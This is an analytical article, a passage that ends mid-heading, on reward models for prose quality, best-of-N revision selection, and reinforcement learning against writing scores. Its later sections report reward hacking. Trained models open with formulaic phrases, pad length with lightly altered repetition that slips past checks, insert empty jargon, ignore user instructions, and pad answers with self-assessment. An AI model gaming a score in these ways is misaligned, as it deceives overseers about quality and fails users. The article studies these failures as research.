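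The random revision fixes some of the draft's worst phrases, such as the prediction "slipping past his lips", but it also adds faults. It mentions that the father had said little about the narrator's writing before, then repeats in the next sentence that he had never said anything like this. A LAMP writer would probably cut one of the two. Near the end, the revision changes the draft's "quiet and steady" voice to the clumsy "his quietness was steady".

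The best revision cuts much more, including the compass, the words that "anchored themselves" in the narrator's mind, and the suitcase "imbued with significance". The sentences are plainer and the story moves faster. Some of the writing is still weak. The father lingers over the pages to take in "the feeling of things", which is vague, and the last line is a familiar way to end a piece about a dead parent. The random revision's ending, a wish to send him an update, is arguably fresher. WQRM scores whole paragraphs, so it can't combine the ending of one candidate with the body of another.

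Both revisions also change what happened. In the random revision, the father keeps expressing his faith throughout the narrator's career, whereas in the draft it echoes in the narrator's thoughts. The best revision has death looming over the narrator, which nothing in the draft suggests, and moves the mementos out of the suitcase. It also makes the narrator "almost sure" that the father's words are true, whereas the draft described the words as "reassuring in their sureness".

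Such changes may be harmless or even welcome in fiction, but in a real memoir they would be errors. WQRM can't penalise them because it scores a revision without comparing it with the draft. Chakrabarty and colleagues warn in the LAMP paper that an LLM editor may introduce false information, but they did not study this because most of their material was fiction. The nine writers ranked overall quality, so their preference is not evidence that the revisions were faithful to the drafts.

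Ranking the versions from shortest to longest also gives the same order as the scores and the experts' rankings. The best revision is 36% shorter than the draft, and much of what it cuts is padding, so brevity and quality are hard to separate here.

The 3.54-point increase in WQRM score is more than twice the gain in the step-by-step edit test, where all of a writer's edits together raised a typical passage by about 1.6 points. A real improvement that much larger than a professional's would be surprising, because writers' edits usually beat LLM edits in the LAMP study. The published example may be unusually favourable, and the highest-scoring of 20 attempts probably owes some of its score to luck.

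### Models that revise as they think

Best-of-N selection makes 20 independent attempts. Later systems revise in sequence, using criticism of one version to write the next. In *Writer-R1* (2026), an LLM's draft is checked against written criteria and revised until its score passes a threshold. Six LLMs needed between 0.68 and 2.45 revisions on average, far fewer than 20. The reported benefit is higher scores, which alone don't show that readers would prefer the result.

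Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, train a model to criticise and revise its own draft while it reasons, before it answers. They had found that letting Alibaba's Qwen3-8B reason before answering raised its score on a hard mathematics test from 20.9 to 67.3, but its score on WritingBench, a set of more than 1,200 writing tasks, rose only from 71.2 to 71.8. The models often checked their work and backtracked in mathematics, but in writing tasks they mostly planned and then wrote.

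To create examples of revision, the researchers paired a writer model with a judge model. The judge scored each draft against criteria for the task and explained the draft's faults. The writer restated this criticism as its own train of thought, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that...", and revised the draft. A revision went into the training data only if it scored higher than the previous draft. The process stopped when the score was high enough or after three rounds.

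After training on 3,000 such examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning. One reward, $R_a$, is 1 if a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference text, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The other, $R_p$, averages over the model's reflections. A reflection earns +1 if it finds a real problem, proposes a suitable fix and carries it out in the final answer, and −1 otherwise. When $R_a$ is above 0, the total reward is

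$$R = 0.25R_a+0.75R_p$$

and when the answer loses, the total is 0. These weights have an odd consequence. A winning answer whose reflections all fail earns $0.25-0.75=-0.5$, which is less than a losing answer earns. Training can therefore punish the better text because of the reasoning that led to it.

The scores rose all the same.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| Original | 71.84 |
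| Trained on the final revised texts only | 76.70 |
| Trained on a larger model's ordinary reasoning | 78.82 |
| Trained on the revised texts with reflections | 80.71 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning on answers | 82.22 |
| The same, with rewards for reflections too | 83.80 |

Training on the reflections as well as the revised texts scored 4.0 points higher than training on the revised texts alone, so the model seems to benefit from seeing how a draft improves. But training it to imitate a larger model's ordinary reasoning came within 1.9 points of the same result, so the benefit specific to reflection looks smaller.

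Liu and colleagues also found that about 70% of the useful reflections on WritingBench improved general quality, such as clarity, depth or completeness. Another 20% corrected facts or logic, and 10% brought the text closer to the user's request.

Language models did nearly all the judging. DeepSeek-V3.1 provided the rewards, and a critic model trained for WritingBench gave the scores in the table. In a separate check of 100 cases, three human experts read the scores and reasons given by three LLM judges and agreed with them 90.3% of the time. This is an easier test for the judges than comparing their rankings with blind human ones, because a person who has just read a plausible argument for a score may well accept it. The experts also checked different judges from the WritingBench critic, on texts from a different model. Nobody asked them whether the trained model wrote better than the original,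 the question the nine writers answered for WQRM's choices.

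## Do these models improve anything beyond polish?

Polish changes a text's wording and sentences but leaves its content, structure and ideas as they were. A larger improvement could be better content, such as a more revealing event or detail, or a better structure, with events in a different order or a fact held back until later. It could also be a more original idea or a stronger voice, the consistent manner that makes a page recognisable as one writer's work.

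In the example about the father and the suitcase, cutting "an embrace that spoke volumes" is polish, while opening at the prize ceremony and working back to the father's death would change the structure. The revision pipeline could hardly have produced that version, because it replaces phrases and sentences in place. WQRM might still score a better-structured version higher if a person or another system wrote it, but only if its training data had trained it to reward better structure.

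### What edits inside a paragraph can teach

LAMP paragraphs are 150 to 400 words long, and the writers replaced spans inside them without reorganising a story. Suppose that the quality of a paragraph is the sum of its content $C$ and its wording $W$, and that an edit changes only the wording, to $W'$. The difference between the two versions is then

$$(C+W')-(C+W)=W'-W$$

The original and edited versions have the same content, so a model that learns only which version is better gets no information about content. The scalar scores can reflect content, since a writer who gave one draft a 3 and another a 7 may well have been reacting to what happens in them. But all the drafts came from three LLMs with similar habits, so the range of content was probably narrow.

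Some expert edits change the content as well as the polish. One writer revealed that a character's boyfriend is black, which gave the scene a tension that the draft lacked, and edits for specificity often add a fact. But edits for missing detail are a small share of the corpus, and adding a detail to a paragraph changes a story much less than giving it a new plot. WQRM also ranks whole stories fairly well, with 80.6% accuracy on *Art or Artifice*, although half of those pairs compare a human story with an AI-generated one.

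In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that style edits don't change structure. They took 10,272 published short stories, had an LLM infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another LLM then answered 304 questions about every story, including how often the narrative jumps in time and how far a surprise makes the reader reinterpret earlier scenes.

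A classifier that used only the 257 questions unrelated to style scored 93.2% at telling human stories from AI stories, on a measure that weights the two groups equally. With LAMP-style edits, the score was 93.9%, so the edits had not made the AI stories any harder to identify by their narrative choices.

The AI stories tended to explain their themes and follow a single, tidy plot. The human stories used more flashbacks and left the morality of the main character's choices more open. A LAMP-style edit could fix part of this, since a writer can delete a sentence in which the narrator states the moral, but deleting sentences won't give a tidy plot flashbacks.

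The LLM that answered the questions read the full text, so style may have influenced its answers about plot. If that influence were large, though, the style edits should have lowered the classifier's score. More seriously, the classifier identifies who wrote a story, not how good it is. Russell and colleagues treat rare combinations of narrative choices as a proxy for originality, and human stories averaged the 71st percentile for rarity, against the 49th for AI stories. But a rare combination can also be confusing, and many good stories make common choices, such as telling events in chronological order.

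### Award-winning authors and their imitators

The Style Mimic part of the WQ benchmark tests whether a judge can tell very good prose from competent prose. It pairs paragraphs by award-winning authors with imitations by MFA students. Each student received 20 samples of an author's work, a description of the author's style, and a summary of the paragraph to recreate. Each of the 50 original paragraphs has three imitations, for a total of 150 pairs.

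The two texts in each Style Mimic pair share most of their content because the student worked from a summary of the original. They differ mainly in execution, including rhythm, choice of detail and voice. Style Mimic therefore tests one kind of improvement beyond polish but provides little evidence about plot or ideas.

| Judge | Accuracy on Style Mimic |
|---|---|
| o1 | 68.7% |
| WQRM, combined version | 67.3% |
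| GPT-4o with five examples | 67.3% |
| WQRM encoder, trained on pairs only | 67.0% |
| Reddit-trained model | 66.8% |
| WQRM encoder, trained on scores only | 59.3% |
| Best Llama version trained on LAMP | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o without examples | 47.7% |

The top five results are practically identical. With 150 pairs, the margin of error is about 7.5 points, and it could be as large as 13 because each original appears in three pairs. Training on expert edits gives no visible advantage here over an LLM judge given five examples or a model trained on Reddit votes.

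The other versions trained on LAMP did worse. Of the ten versions Chakrabarty and colleagues tested, five scored below 45%, meaning they usually favoured the student's imitation. If training on edits reliably taught a model to recognise a distinctive voice, most of the ten should have beaten chance.

This may be because good authors deliberately do things that LAMP's writers removed from LLM drafts. In one pair, Cheryl Strayed's account of her mother's last day ends with "Blue, blue eyes. Daggers of blue wanting and wanting. To stay, to stay." A model that has learned to penalise repetition and ornament might well give this a lower score. The student's more even version compares the eyes to a frozen lake and interprets the look in them as "a commitment to her own dignity". A LAMP writer might cut that phrase as exposition, but the student's version has none of the repetition that makes Strayed's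 ending sound desperate.

Sentence length poses the same problem. LAMP's writers often broke up long sentences, but David Foster Wallace, another of the 50 authors, is known for them. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* quotes a lay reader who found the sentences in an imitation of Wallace "unbearably long". A long sentence that might be a fault in an LLM's description of a flooded street can be part of the voice in a Wallace essay. WQRM never receives the instruction, so its score can't account for the fact that the writer was imitating Wallace.

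The labels are also based on the assumption that the student's paragraph is always the worse one. This may occasionally be wrong, so the highest achievable accuracy is probably below 100%.

LLM judges may have had an unfair advantage because they could have seen the originals in training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and two other models to expand plot summaries, and the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. A judge that has memorised a book might favour a passage because it is familiar. GPT-4o scored 47.7% before it received examples, so familiarity alone evidently wasn't enough. The LLM judges' results may still overstate how well they recognise quality in prose they have never seen.

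### Giving the model better content

Chakrabarty and colleagues also used a retrained WQRM to study how much weak content hurts LLM prose. They wrote two versions of each of the 50 Style Mimic instructions. One short version, about 30 words long, describes a Christmas with a father's new family and a daughter's excuse to stay behind.

The detailed version has 150 to 200 words. It specifies the father's gift of cash, his invitation to Disney World, and the daughter's invented excuse about school. It also includes the relief she senses in her father and his new partner when she declines. That detail makes the scene painful, and an LLM given the short prompt would have to invent it. The detailed prompts were often half to three-quarters as long as the requested paragraph.

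Before scoring the results, the researchers added 180 published paragraphs to WQRM's training data, because LAMP contains no prose that people wrote from scratch:

- 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, 20 from each, all with a score of 10
- 80 paragraphs by MFA students, published in literary magazines, all with a score of 7.5

No reader had scored these paragraphs. The researchers chose 7.5 as the midpoint between 5, which they treated as average, and 10. The table shows the retrained model's median scores.

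| Writer | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs | 4.8 to 6.6 | About 7.0 for the newest models |
| MFA students | – | 8.6 |

The award-winning authors' original paragraphs had a median of 8.9. GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from early 2025, reached about 7.0. Several generations have replaced these models since, so the scores don't measure current LLMs. Chakrabarty and colleagues concluded that the LLMs of the time wrote poorly without good content and were still far behind trained writers when they had it.

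#### Is the result circular?

The five authors whose paragraphs received a 10 are also among the 50 in Style Mimic. The retrained model was therefore trained on their writing before it scored their paragraphs in the test. The researchers do not say whether they excluded the test paragraphs from the training data.

This overlap can't explain much of the authors' high median. Even if the five authors took the top five places, removing them would leave 45 authors and move the median down by only two or three places. The researchers reasonably point out that the model gave high scores to many authors it had not trained on.

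The labels are a bigger problem. In the new training data, every paragraph that a human wrote from scratch has a score of 7.5 or 10, while LLM drafts mostly score lower. A model could fit these labels quite well just by recognising unedited human prose. Squared error would then push its score for all such prose towards the average of the labels:

$$\frac{100\times 10+80\times 7.5}{180}\approx 8.9$$

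This is the same as the award-winning authors' median of 8.9. The MFA students' median is 8.6, although the researchers assigned 7.5 to published student work. The labels put award-winning authors 2.5 points above MFA students, but the model's medians for the two groups differ by only 0.3.

The exact match may be a coincidence, because a median is not an average and the model also trained on other examples. The students in the test were also working with an award-winning author's content and style, so their paragraphs may have been better than a 7.5. But recognising human prose is easy for this kind of model. In *StoryScope*, a ModernBERT classifier that read at most 512 tokens of each story separated human from AI fiction with a score of 99.9%. The gap between humans and LLMs is therefore weak evidence about quality, since a detector would have produced a similar one.

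Comparing detailed prompts with short ones is more informative, because both produce LLM prose. With short prompts, no LLM had a median score above 6.6, so the extra detail must have raised the median of each of the three newest models by at least about 0.4 points. The retrained score seems to respond to something that comes with better content.

Even this has a more superficial explanation. The researchers derived the detailed prompts from the authors' paragraphs, and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* notes that summaries of this kind often contain exact phrases from the source. The LLM could have copied some of the author's wording from the prompt. Concrete instructions also leave less room for stock phrases, so the wording may have improved along with the content. Having expert readers rank the short-prompt and detailed-prompt versions blind would show whether the improvement is real and whether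 it goes beyond the wording.

### Training on an author's complete works

Expert edits teach a model what to remove from a draft. Another approach is to fine-tune an LLM on the books of an author with a strong voice. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared this approach with ordinary prompting.

Their study used 50 acclaimed authors and 28 MFA-trained writers, and Style Mimic's imitations appear to come from the same exercise. The writers earned $75 for each imitation of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same samples, style descriptions and content summaries as the writers.

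The researchers also bought all the available books by 30 living authors and split them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They used GPT-4o to describe the content of each passage, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into that author's prose. They kept the passage that the humans had imitated out of each author's training data.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI imitations without knowing which was which. None of the writers judged their own work. The table shows the estimated probability that a reader would choose the AI version, as reported in *ChatGPT aprendeu a imitar Haruki Murakami, Salman Rushdie e Kazuo Ishiguro*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Revista Bula.

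| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, better writing | 19.3% | 57.8% |
| MFA-trained, closer to the author's style | 32.0% | 74.1% |
| General, better writing | 62.1% | 69.9% |
| General, closer to the author's style | 52.5% | 80.3% |

The experts' preference for the fine-tuned AI on quality is modest. The study reports it as an odds ratio of 1.87, which sounds larger than it is. If $p$ is the probability of choosing the AI text, the ratio compares the odds of choosing the AI text with the odds of choosing the human one:

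$$\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

A ratio of 1.87 corresponds to a probability of about 58%, and the reported 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 3.02 corresponds to roughly 52% to 63%. The result is based on only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, one per author, each compared with three human imitations.

#### How the prose changed

In both versions of a passage in the style of Marilynne Robinson, a narrator longs for a berry, misses someone called Sylvie, and imagines the statue of a woman in the woods. The human imitator writes "I don't know how to put it" and compares Sylvie to a mouse. The fine-tuned model opens with a general claim, "Craving and its indulgence are really one and the same thing", and continues in long, formal sentences.

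An expert reader praised the rhythm of a sentence in which the wind dies, the sun sinks and the side of the house cools. Much of the passage is ornate, but the ornament suits Robinson and is part of a consistent voice. Creating such a voice is a larger change than replacing a cliché. A LAMP writer who saw the passage in an unlabelled LLM draft might have simplified it.

Some of the improvement was still polish. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, three features of style, most importantly the density of clichés, accounted for about a quarter of the link between looking machine-made and losing the experts' vote. After fine-tuning, these features accounted for almost none of it.

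Dhillon said in an interview for the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) that experts disliked over-explained emotions and stock metaphors in the prompted excerpts. LAMP's writers cut the same things. Fine-tuning seems to have both removed these faults and added a voice, and the study can't fully separate the two effects.

Readers can also prefer a text's style without preferring its quality. Imitations of Kazuo Ishiguro won 94% of comparisons on style but only 49% on quality, according to Revista Bula. Experts made just nine of the 72 comparisons for each author, so these figures mostly reflect general readers' taste.

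Tony Tulathimutte's voice was harder to imitate. The more convincing of Dhillon's two explanations is that Tulathimutte uses transgressive humour, internet slang and sudden changes of tone, which a model can easily make bland. Dhillon also suggested that Tulathimutte had written too few books for the model to learn from, but the study found almost no relation between the amount of training text and readers' preferences.

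#### Objections to the comparison

The fine-tuned model beat MFA-trained imitators but wasn't compared with the authors they imitated. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* explains that the researchers left out the authors' own writing because readers might have recognised it or found it online. The result therefore doesn't show that the model writes as well as Robinson or Ishiguro.

Imitating somebody else may also not bring out a writer's best work. Revista Bula reports that one participant said she worked under time constraints and treated the exercise as a paid task. The researchers set no time limit, but a payment of $75 per excerpt limits how long most people will spend on it. Another participant, after learning she had chosen AI text, worried that she had looked mainly for readability and favoured the easier excerpt over the more distinctive one.

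The researchers checked for copying and found little overlap between the AI excerpts and the originals. But *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* shows that very similar fine-tuning can make a model reproduce long memorised passages, so an application built this way would need its own checks for copying.

The most important limit here is that the prompt supplied the content. The model did not have to decide that the narrator should imagine a statue, or where that moment belonged in a novel. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* acknowledges that plot, character development and structure may not show up in excerpts of this length. Dhillon expects style imitation to carry over to longer work, but calls coherence across a whole book the bigger challenge.

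The evidence that fine-tuning on complete works improves voice is therefore stronger than the evidence for expert edits, but neither approach has been shown to improve plot or ideas. WQRM can score any paragraph, while each fine-tuned model imitates one author and needs that author's books. Training a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author in computing, but a person would still need to turn that text into a coherent book.

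### Fiction by newer models

The LLMs that Chakrabarty and colleagues scored in 2025 are out of date. *Fabula* (2026), a project to build a storytelling assistant with writers, notes that LLMs' apparent creative writing skills improve as new models appear. It also lists writers' earlier complaints, including clichés, predictable endings and a lack of subtext. A predictable ending is harder to edit out than a cliché because its cause is usually many pages earlier.

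Professional writers still find problems of this larger kind. Surge AI, which provides human evaluations of AI models, runs a leaderboard called Hemingway-bench, on which screenwriters, poets, copy-editors and other experienced writers judge the models' work. Surge reports that even top models lose track of a scene. In one story, a character sits down in a diner booth but later falls out of a chair. A story can contain this kind of mistake even if every sentence is well written. WQRM might catch it if both moments were in the same paragraph, but a LAMP-style system that works on paragraphs separately would miss it if they were in different ones.

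Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that expert evaluation is necessary, and an example doesn't establish how common the problem is. Less specialised readers often see no gap. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human evaluators rated human and AI stories without knowing their origin. Their ratings of the two groups differed significantly on only two of 11 dimensions, authenticity and elaboration, and favoured the AI stories on both. An LLM judge's ratings of the two groups differed on all 11.

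The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine* describes three experiments by Sears and Weisberg with 2,587 American participants. In one, readers rated ChatGPT stories as better and more absorbing than stories from literary journals. They also gave higher ratings to stories labelled as human, regardless of who had written them. The study used an older version of ChatGPT and only three stories of each kind, which is too little to establish how AI fiction compares with literary fiction in general. The results suggest that general readers don't need an MFA writer's polish or a complicated structure to enjoy a short story.

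Originality may depend partly on how LLMs are trained. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measured how predictable each next word in a story was to an LLM. The LLMs' own continuations were more predictable than the professional authors', and the gap was larger for models trained to follow instructions or to reason than for their base models. Part of the gap comes from the method, because the same LLM wrote the continuations and measured their predictability, and LLMs tend to choose words to which they assign high probability.

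Less predictable stories tended to receive higher quality scores, up to a point where further unpredictability brought little benefit. This matters for best-of-N selection because WQRM can only select from the revisions it is given. If all 20 handle a scene predictably, it can select the one with the cleanest sentences but not a more surprising version.

A reward model for originality or voice would also need experts to agree on what makes writing good. Writers can often agree that a phrase is stale, but they may want quite different replacements. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* that disagreement between creative professionals reflects genuine differences in taste, and that evaluations should preserve it instead of treating it as noise. A single score from 1 to 10 can't preserve it, because if half of the experts love a strange opening and the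 other half hate it, the average may be the same as for one they all find acceptable.

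## What happens when a writing score becomes a training target?

Best-of-N selection leaves the LLM unchanged, but a developer could also use WQRM's score to train the LLM with reinforcement learning. The LLM would write many texts, WQRM would score them, and training would make the LLM more likely to write texts like those that scored well.

No published study seems to have trained a writing model against WQRM or any other score learned from expert edits. The closest is *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), which removed some of the requirements from writing requests that had several. It trained a reward model to score an answer to the full request above an answer to the reduced one, then trained a writing model against that reward model. Like edits, these pairs isolate one kind of difference, but the difference is a neglected requirement rather than weak prose. Any prediction about training against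 WQRM therefore has to rely on evidence from other writing rewards.

### How hard best-of-20 pushes on the score

Any reward model gives some bad texts high scores, and a method that favours high scores more strongly will find more of these texts. Researchers usually measure the strength of this preference with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the method has moved an LLM's output from what it would ordinarily write.

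Best-of-N has an exact formula if no two texts get the same score. Let $u$ be the share of the LLM's possible outputs that score below a given text. For an ordinary output, every value of $u$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For the best of $N$ outputs, the probability density is $Nu^{N-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

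$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.

| Candidates | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 nats |
| 20 | 2.05 nats |
| 100 | 3.62 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats |
| 60,000 | 10.00 nats |

Choosing among 20 revisions is a mild test of a reward model. It can make any text at most 20 times as likely, so a strange text that the LLM would almost never write stays very unlikely, however high its score.

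Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. Each training step starts from the LLM that the previous step produced, so small changes in the same direction add up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that without a penalty for divergence, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the training would roughly quadruple it.

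Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning can change an LLM in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without putting more pressure on the score. When they compared the methods at equal reward scores instead, the results looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in real quality. Reinforcement learning is the more severe test mainly because it can continue for much longer.

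### Where more optimisation starts to hurt

Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human readers because human judgments were too expensive at this scale. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preference labels, optimised an LLM's answers against one of the small models, and tracked the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the small model's score kept rising, a pattern called over-optimisation.

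With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fitted the change in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ how quickly it fades, and both differ between the two methods. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d=\alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. The researchers chose this curve after testing up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

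Nobody has estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for WQRM. Experts could rank the revisions that WQRM scores highest out of 5, 20, 100 and 1,000 revisions of the same drafts. This would show how many revisions WQRM can choose from before the quality of its top choice starts to fall, and it would require no training.

Random errors in a score don't explain why quality falls. Suppose that the score is quality $Q$ plus independent noise $Z$, both following bell curves. Each extra point of score then brings an expected gain in quality of

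$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

This is less than a full point but never negative, so stronger selection would always help a little. A fall in quality must have another cause, such as texts so unlike the training data that the reward model systematically misjudges them.

WQRM never receives the instruction, so a model trained on its score alone could earn the highest reward by returning the same excellent paragraph to every user. Training might also favour short, plain paragraphs with very little in them, because LAMP's writers cut more often than they added. Best-of-20 selection limits both failures because all 20 candidates are revisions of the same draft.

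#### How much pressure can 1,000 pairs support?

Gao and colleagues found that training reward models on more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely beat chance. WQRM learned from 1,000 edited pairs and beat chance on held-out LAMP texts, so that threshold doesn't directly apply to it, perhaps because edits give a cleaner signal. But 1,000 pairs is still a small dataset for a reward model used as a training target.

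A newer theory connects the amount of data to the amount of pressure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the improvement from $M$ comparisons and a divergence of $K$ nats:

$$\text{gain}\leq\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible responses, and $p$ is the share of them that would suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the data cannot support further gains, and more optimisation only adds risk.

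For 1,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6 if $p$ is 1, well above the 2.05 nats of best-of-20. If $p$ is 0.001, it is only 1.1, which is below best-of-20. There is no obvious way to measure $p$ for paragraphs of prose, so the theory can't provide a safe limit for WQRM. It also assumes that a comparison provides no information about texts outside the dataset, whereas a real reward model generalises.

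The limit on the gain rises slowly with more comparisons because it grows with the square root of a logarithm. With $p$ at 1, a thousand times as many comparisons would raise the limit by 38%. In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human readers, Aouad and colleagues found that this square root of a logarithm fitted the results better than the alternatives they tried. If the same pattern holds for prose, collecting many more edits of the same kind would help only modestly.

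### What writers learned to exploit

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B to write texts of thousands of words. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which an LLM writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. If answer $i$ gets reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

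Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

The researchers averaged the advantages from three rewards. The first came from a reward model trained on human preferences between texts, the second was highest when the length fell inside a target range, and the third checked the format and penalised repetition. The researchers left out the usual penalty for diverging from the original LLM.

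LongWriter-Zero reached an Elo rating of 1,447 on the researchers' own test, compared with 1,343 for both DeepSeek-R1 and the much larger Qwen3-235B. Qwen2.5-72B judged that test and was also the starting point for the writing reward model, so the judge and the reward model may share some preferences. Three human annotators also preferred LongWriter-Zero to both rivals, though they declared more ties than the model judge did. LongWriter-Zero's weakest field on WritingBench was literature and art, where it scored 8.4 out of 10 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.6.

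Wu and colleagues also describe how the model exploited its rewards:

- It opened texts with formulas such as "Early morning", which reliably scored well.
- It reached the target length by repeating passages with slight changes, which got past the check for repetition.
- It inserted sophisticated-sounding terms where they added nothing to the meaning.

Stronger checks substantially reduced these habits but didn't remove them. The researchers don't report how often the habits occurred, so it is hard to tell how much they spoiled the texts.

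A score learned from edits might discourage stock phrases and needless repetition, because LAMP's writers cut both. But WQRM learned from single paragraphs, so its training did not cover repetition across a long report, such as a late paragraph that rewords an early one.

#### Good prose that ignores the request

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can ignore instructions when a writing score is its only reward. In one example, a doctor asks for a reply to a patient's thank-you letter and dictates the exact opening sentence. The model trained only on writing quality produced a warm, professional letter but left that sentence out.

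Their writing reward model learned from 200,000 human comparisons. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, checked whether a text met every requirement in the request. Simply averaging the two signals can still reward a beautiful text that breaks the rules, so the researchers subtract a penalty $\delta$ from each text that breaks one. Suppose that $k$ of $n$ texts break a rule and the best of these scored $r_{\max}$. The penalty has to satisfy

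$$\delta\geq\frac{n\,r_{\max}+n\gamma-\sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

where $\gamma$ is how far below the group's average such a text must end up. Say that three texts have a total score of 19, and the only one that breaks a rule scored 8. With $\gamma=1$, the penalty is $(24+3-19)/2=4$. The offending text drops from 8 to 4, the average drops from 6.3 to 5, and training now makes that text less likely.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. ComplexBench and IFEval measure how well a model follows instructions.

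| Reward | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Instruction checks only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR's penalty | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

The writing-only model also became verbose, averaging over 1,400 tokens per response. Liao and colleagues report its WritingBench score as 7.05 in their table but 6.35 in their text, so its gain in quality is uncertain, but it clearly became worse at following instructions. In a human evaluation of 200 cases, RLMR's model won 45.5% of its comparisons with the writing-only model, and some of the rest were ties.

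RLMR's writing reward model sees the prompt, but WQRM doesn't. A model trained against WQRM would therefore need a separate check for following the prompt even more, and probably another for factual accuracy. R2-Write addresses a related problem by giving losing answers no reward, so that impressive reasoning isn't rewarded when the text is poor.

### When the more accurate reward trained the worse writer

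A reward model's benchmark accuracy does not reliably predict how well it will train a writing model. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models on Chinese writing: a scalar model that gave each text a number, and a pairwise model that wrote a critique of two texts and then scored both.

The scalar model correctly predicted held-out human preferences about creative writing 64.7% of the time, and the pairwise model 57.5%. The researchers trained the scalar model on about 200,000 comparisons and the pairwise model on a filtered set of about 10,000. They also had to stop training the pairwise model early because training had become too slow.

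The researchers then used each reward model to train a copy of Qwen3-32B. For the pairwise reward, they picked one answer at random from each group as a temporary reference. An answer earned +1 if it beat the reference and −1 otherwise. The reference therefore improved along with the model being trained.

| | Scalar reward | Pairwise reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on creative writing preferences | 64.7% | 57.5% |
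| Trained writer, researchers' own test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Trained writer, WritingBench | 8.87 | 8.29 |

The writer trained on the scalar reward began producing gibberish early in training. Its responses were 45% longer than the other writer's and contained seven times as much text explaining how well they had met the request. It still scored higher on WritingBench. This weakens the case for any writing model supported mainly by its WritingBench score, such as R2-Write, and much of the case for LongWriter-Zero.

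Jia and colleagues changed the training algorithm along with the reward, so the pairwise format may not account for all of the improvement. The pairwise version's advantage shrank when they started from a model that already wrote fairly well. With that model, human evaluators judged the pairwise version better in 28 cases, worse in 18 and equal in 120, a split that chance could easily produce. The collapse may depend on starting from a model that had not been trained as an assistant.

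*Rubric Curriculum RL*, presented at ICML 2026, supports the same conclusion. Its method combines pairwise judgments with criteria that change during training, to keep the model from relying on one trick to score well. The model kept improving beyond 1,000 training steps, while the comparison methods stalled or collapsed within a few hundred. Readers preferred its stories to the original model's about 70% of the time. Again, the design changes two things at once, so these results don't separate the effect of the pairwise judgments from that of the changing criteria.

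These results leave open which version of WQRM to use as a training reward. The scalar encoder's lead on the WQ benchmark shows that it judges finished texts better, but not that it would be the safer reward.

### Rubrics learned from expert originals

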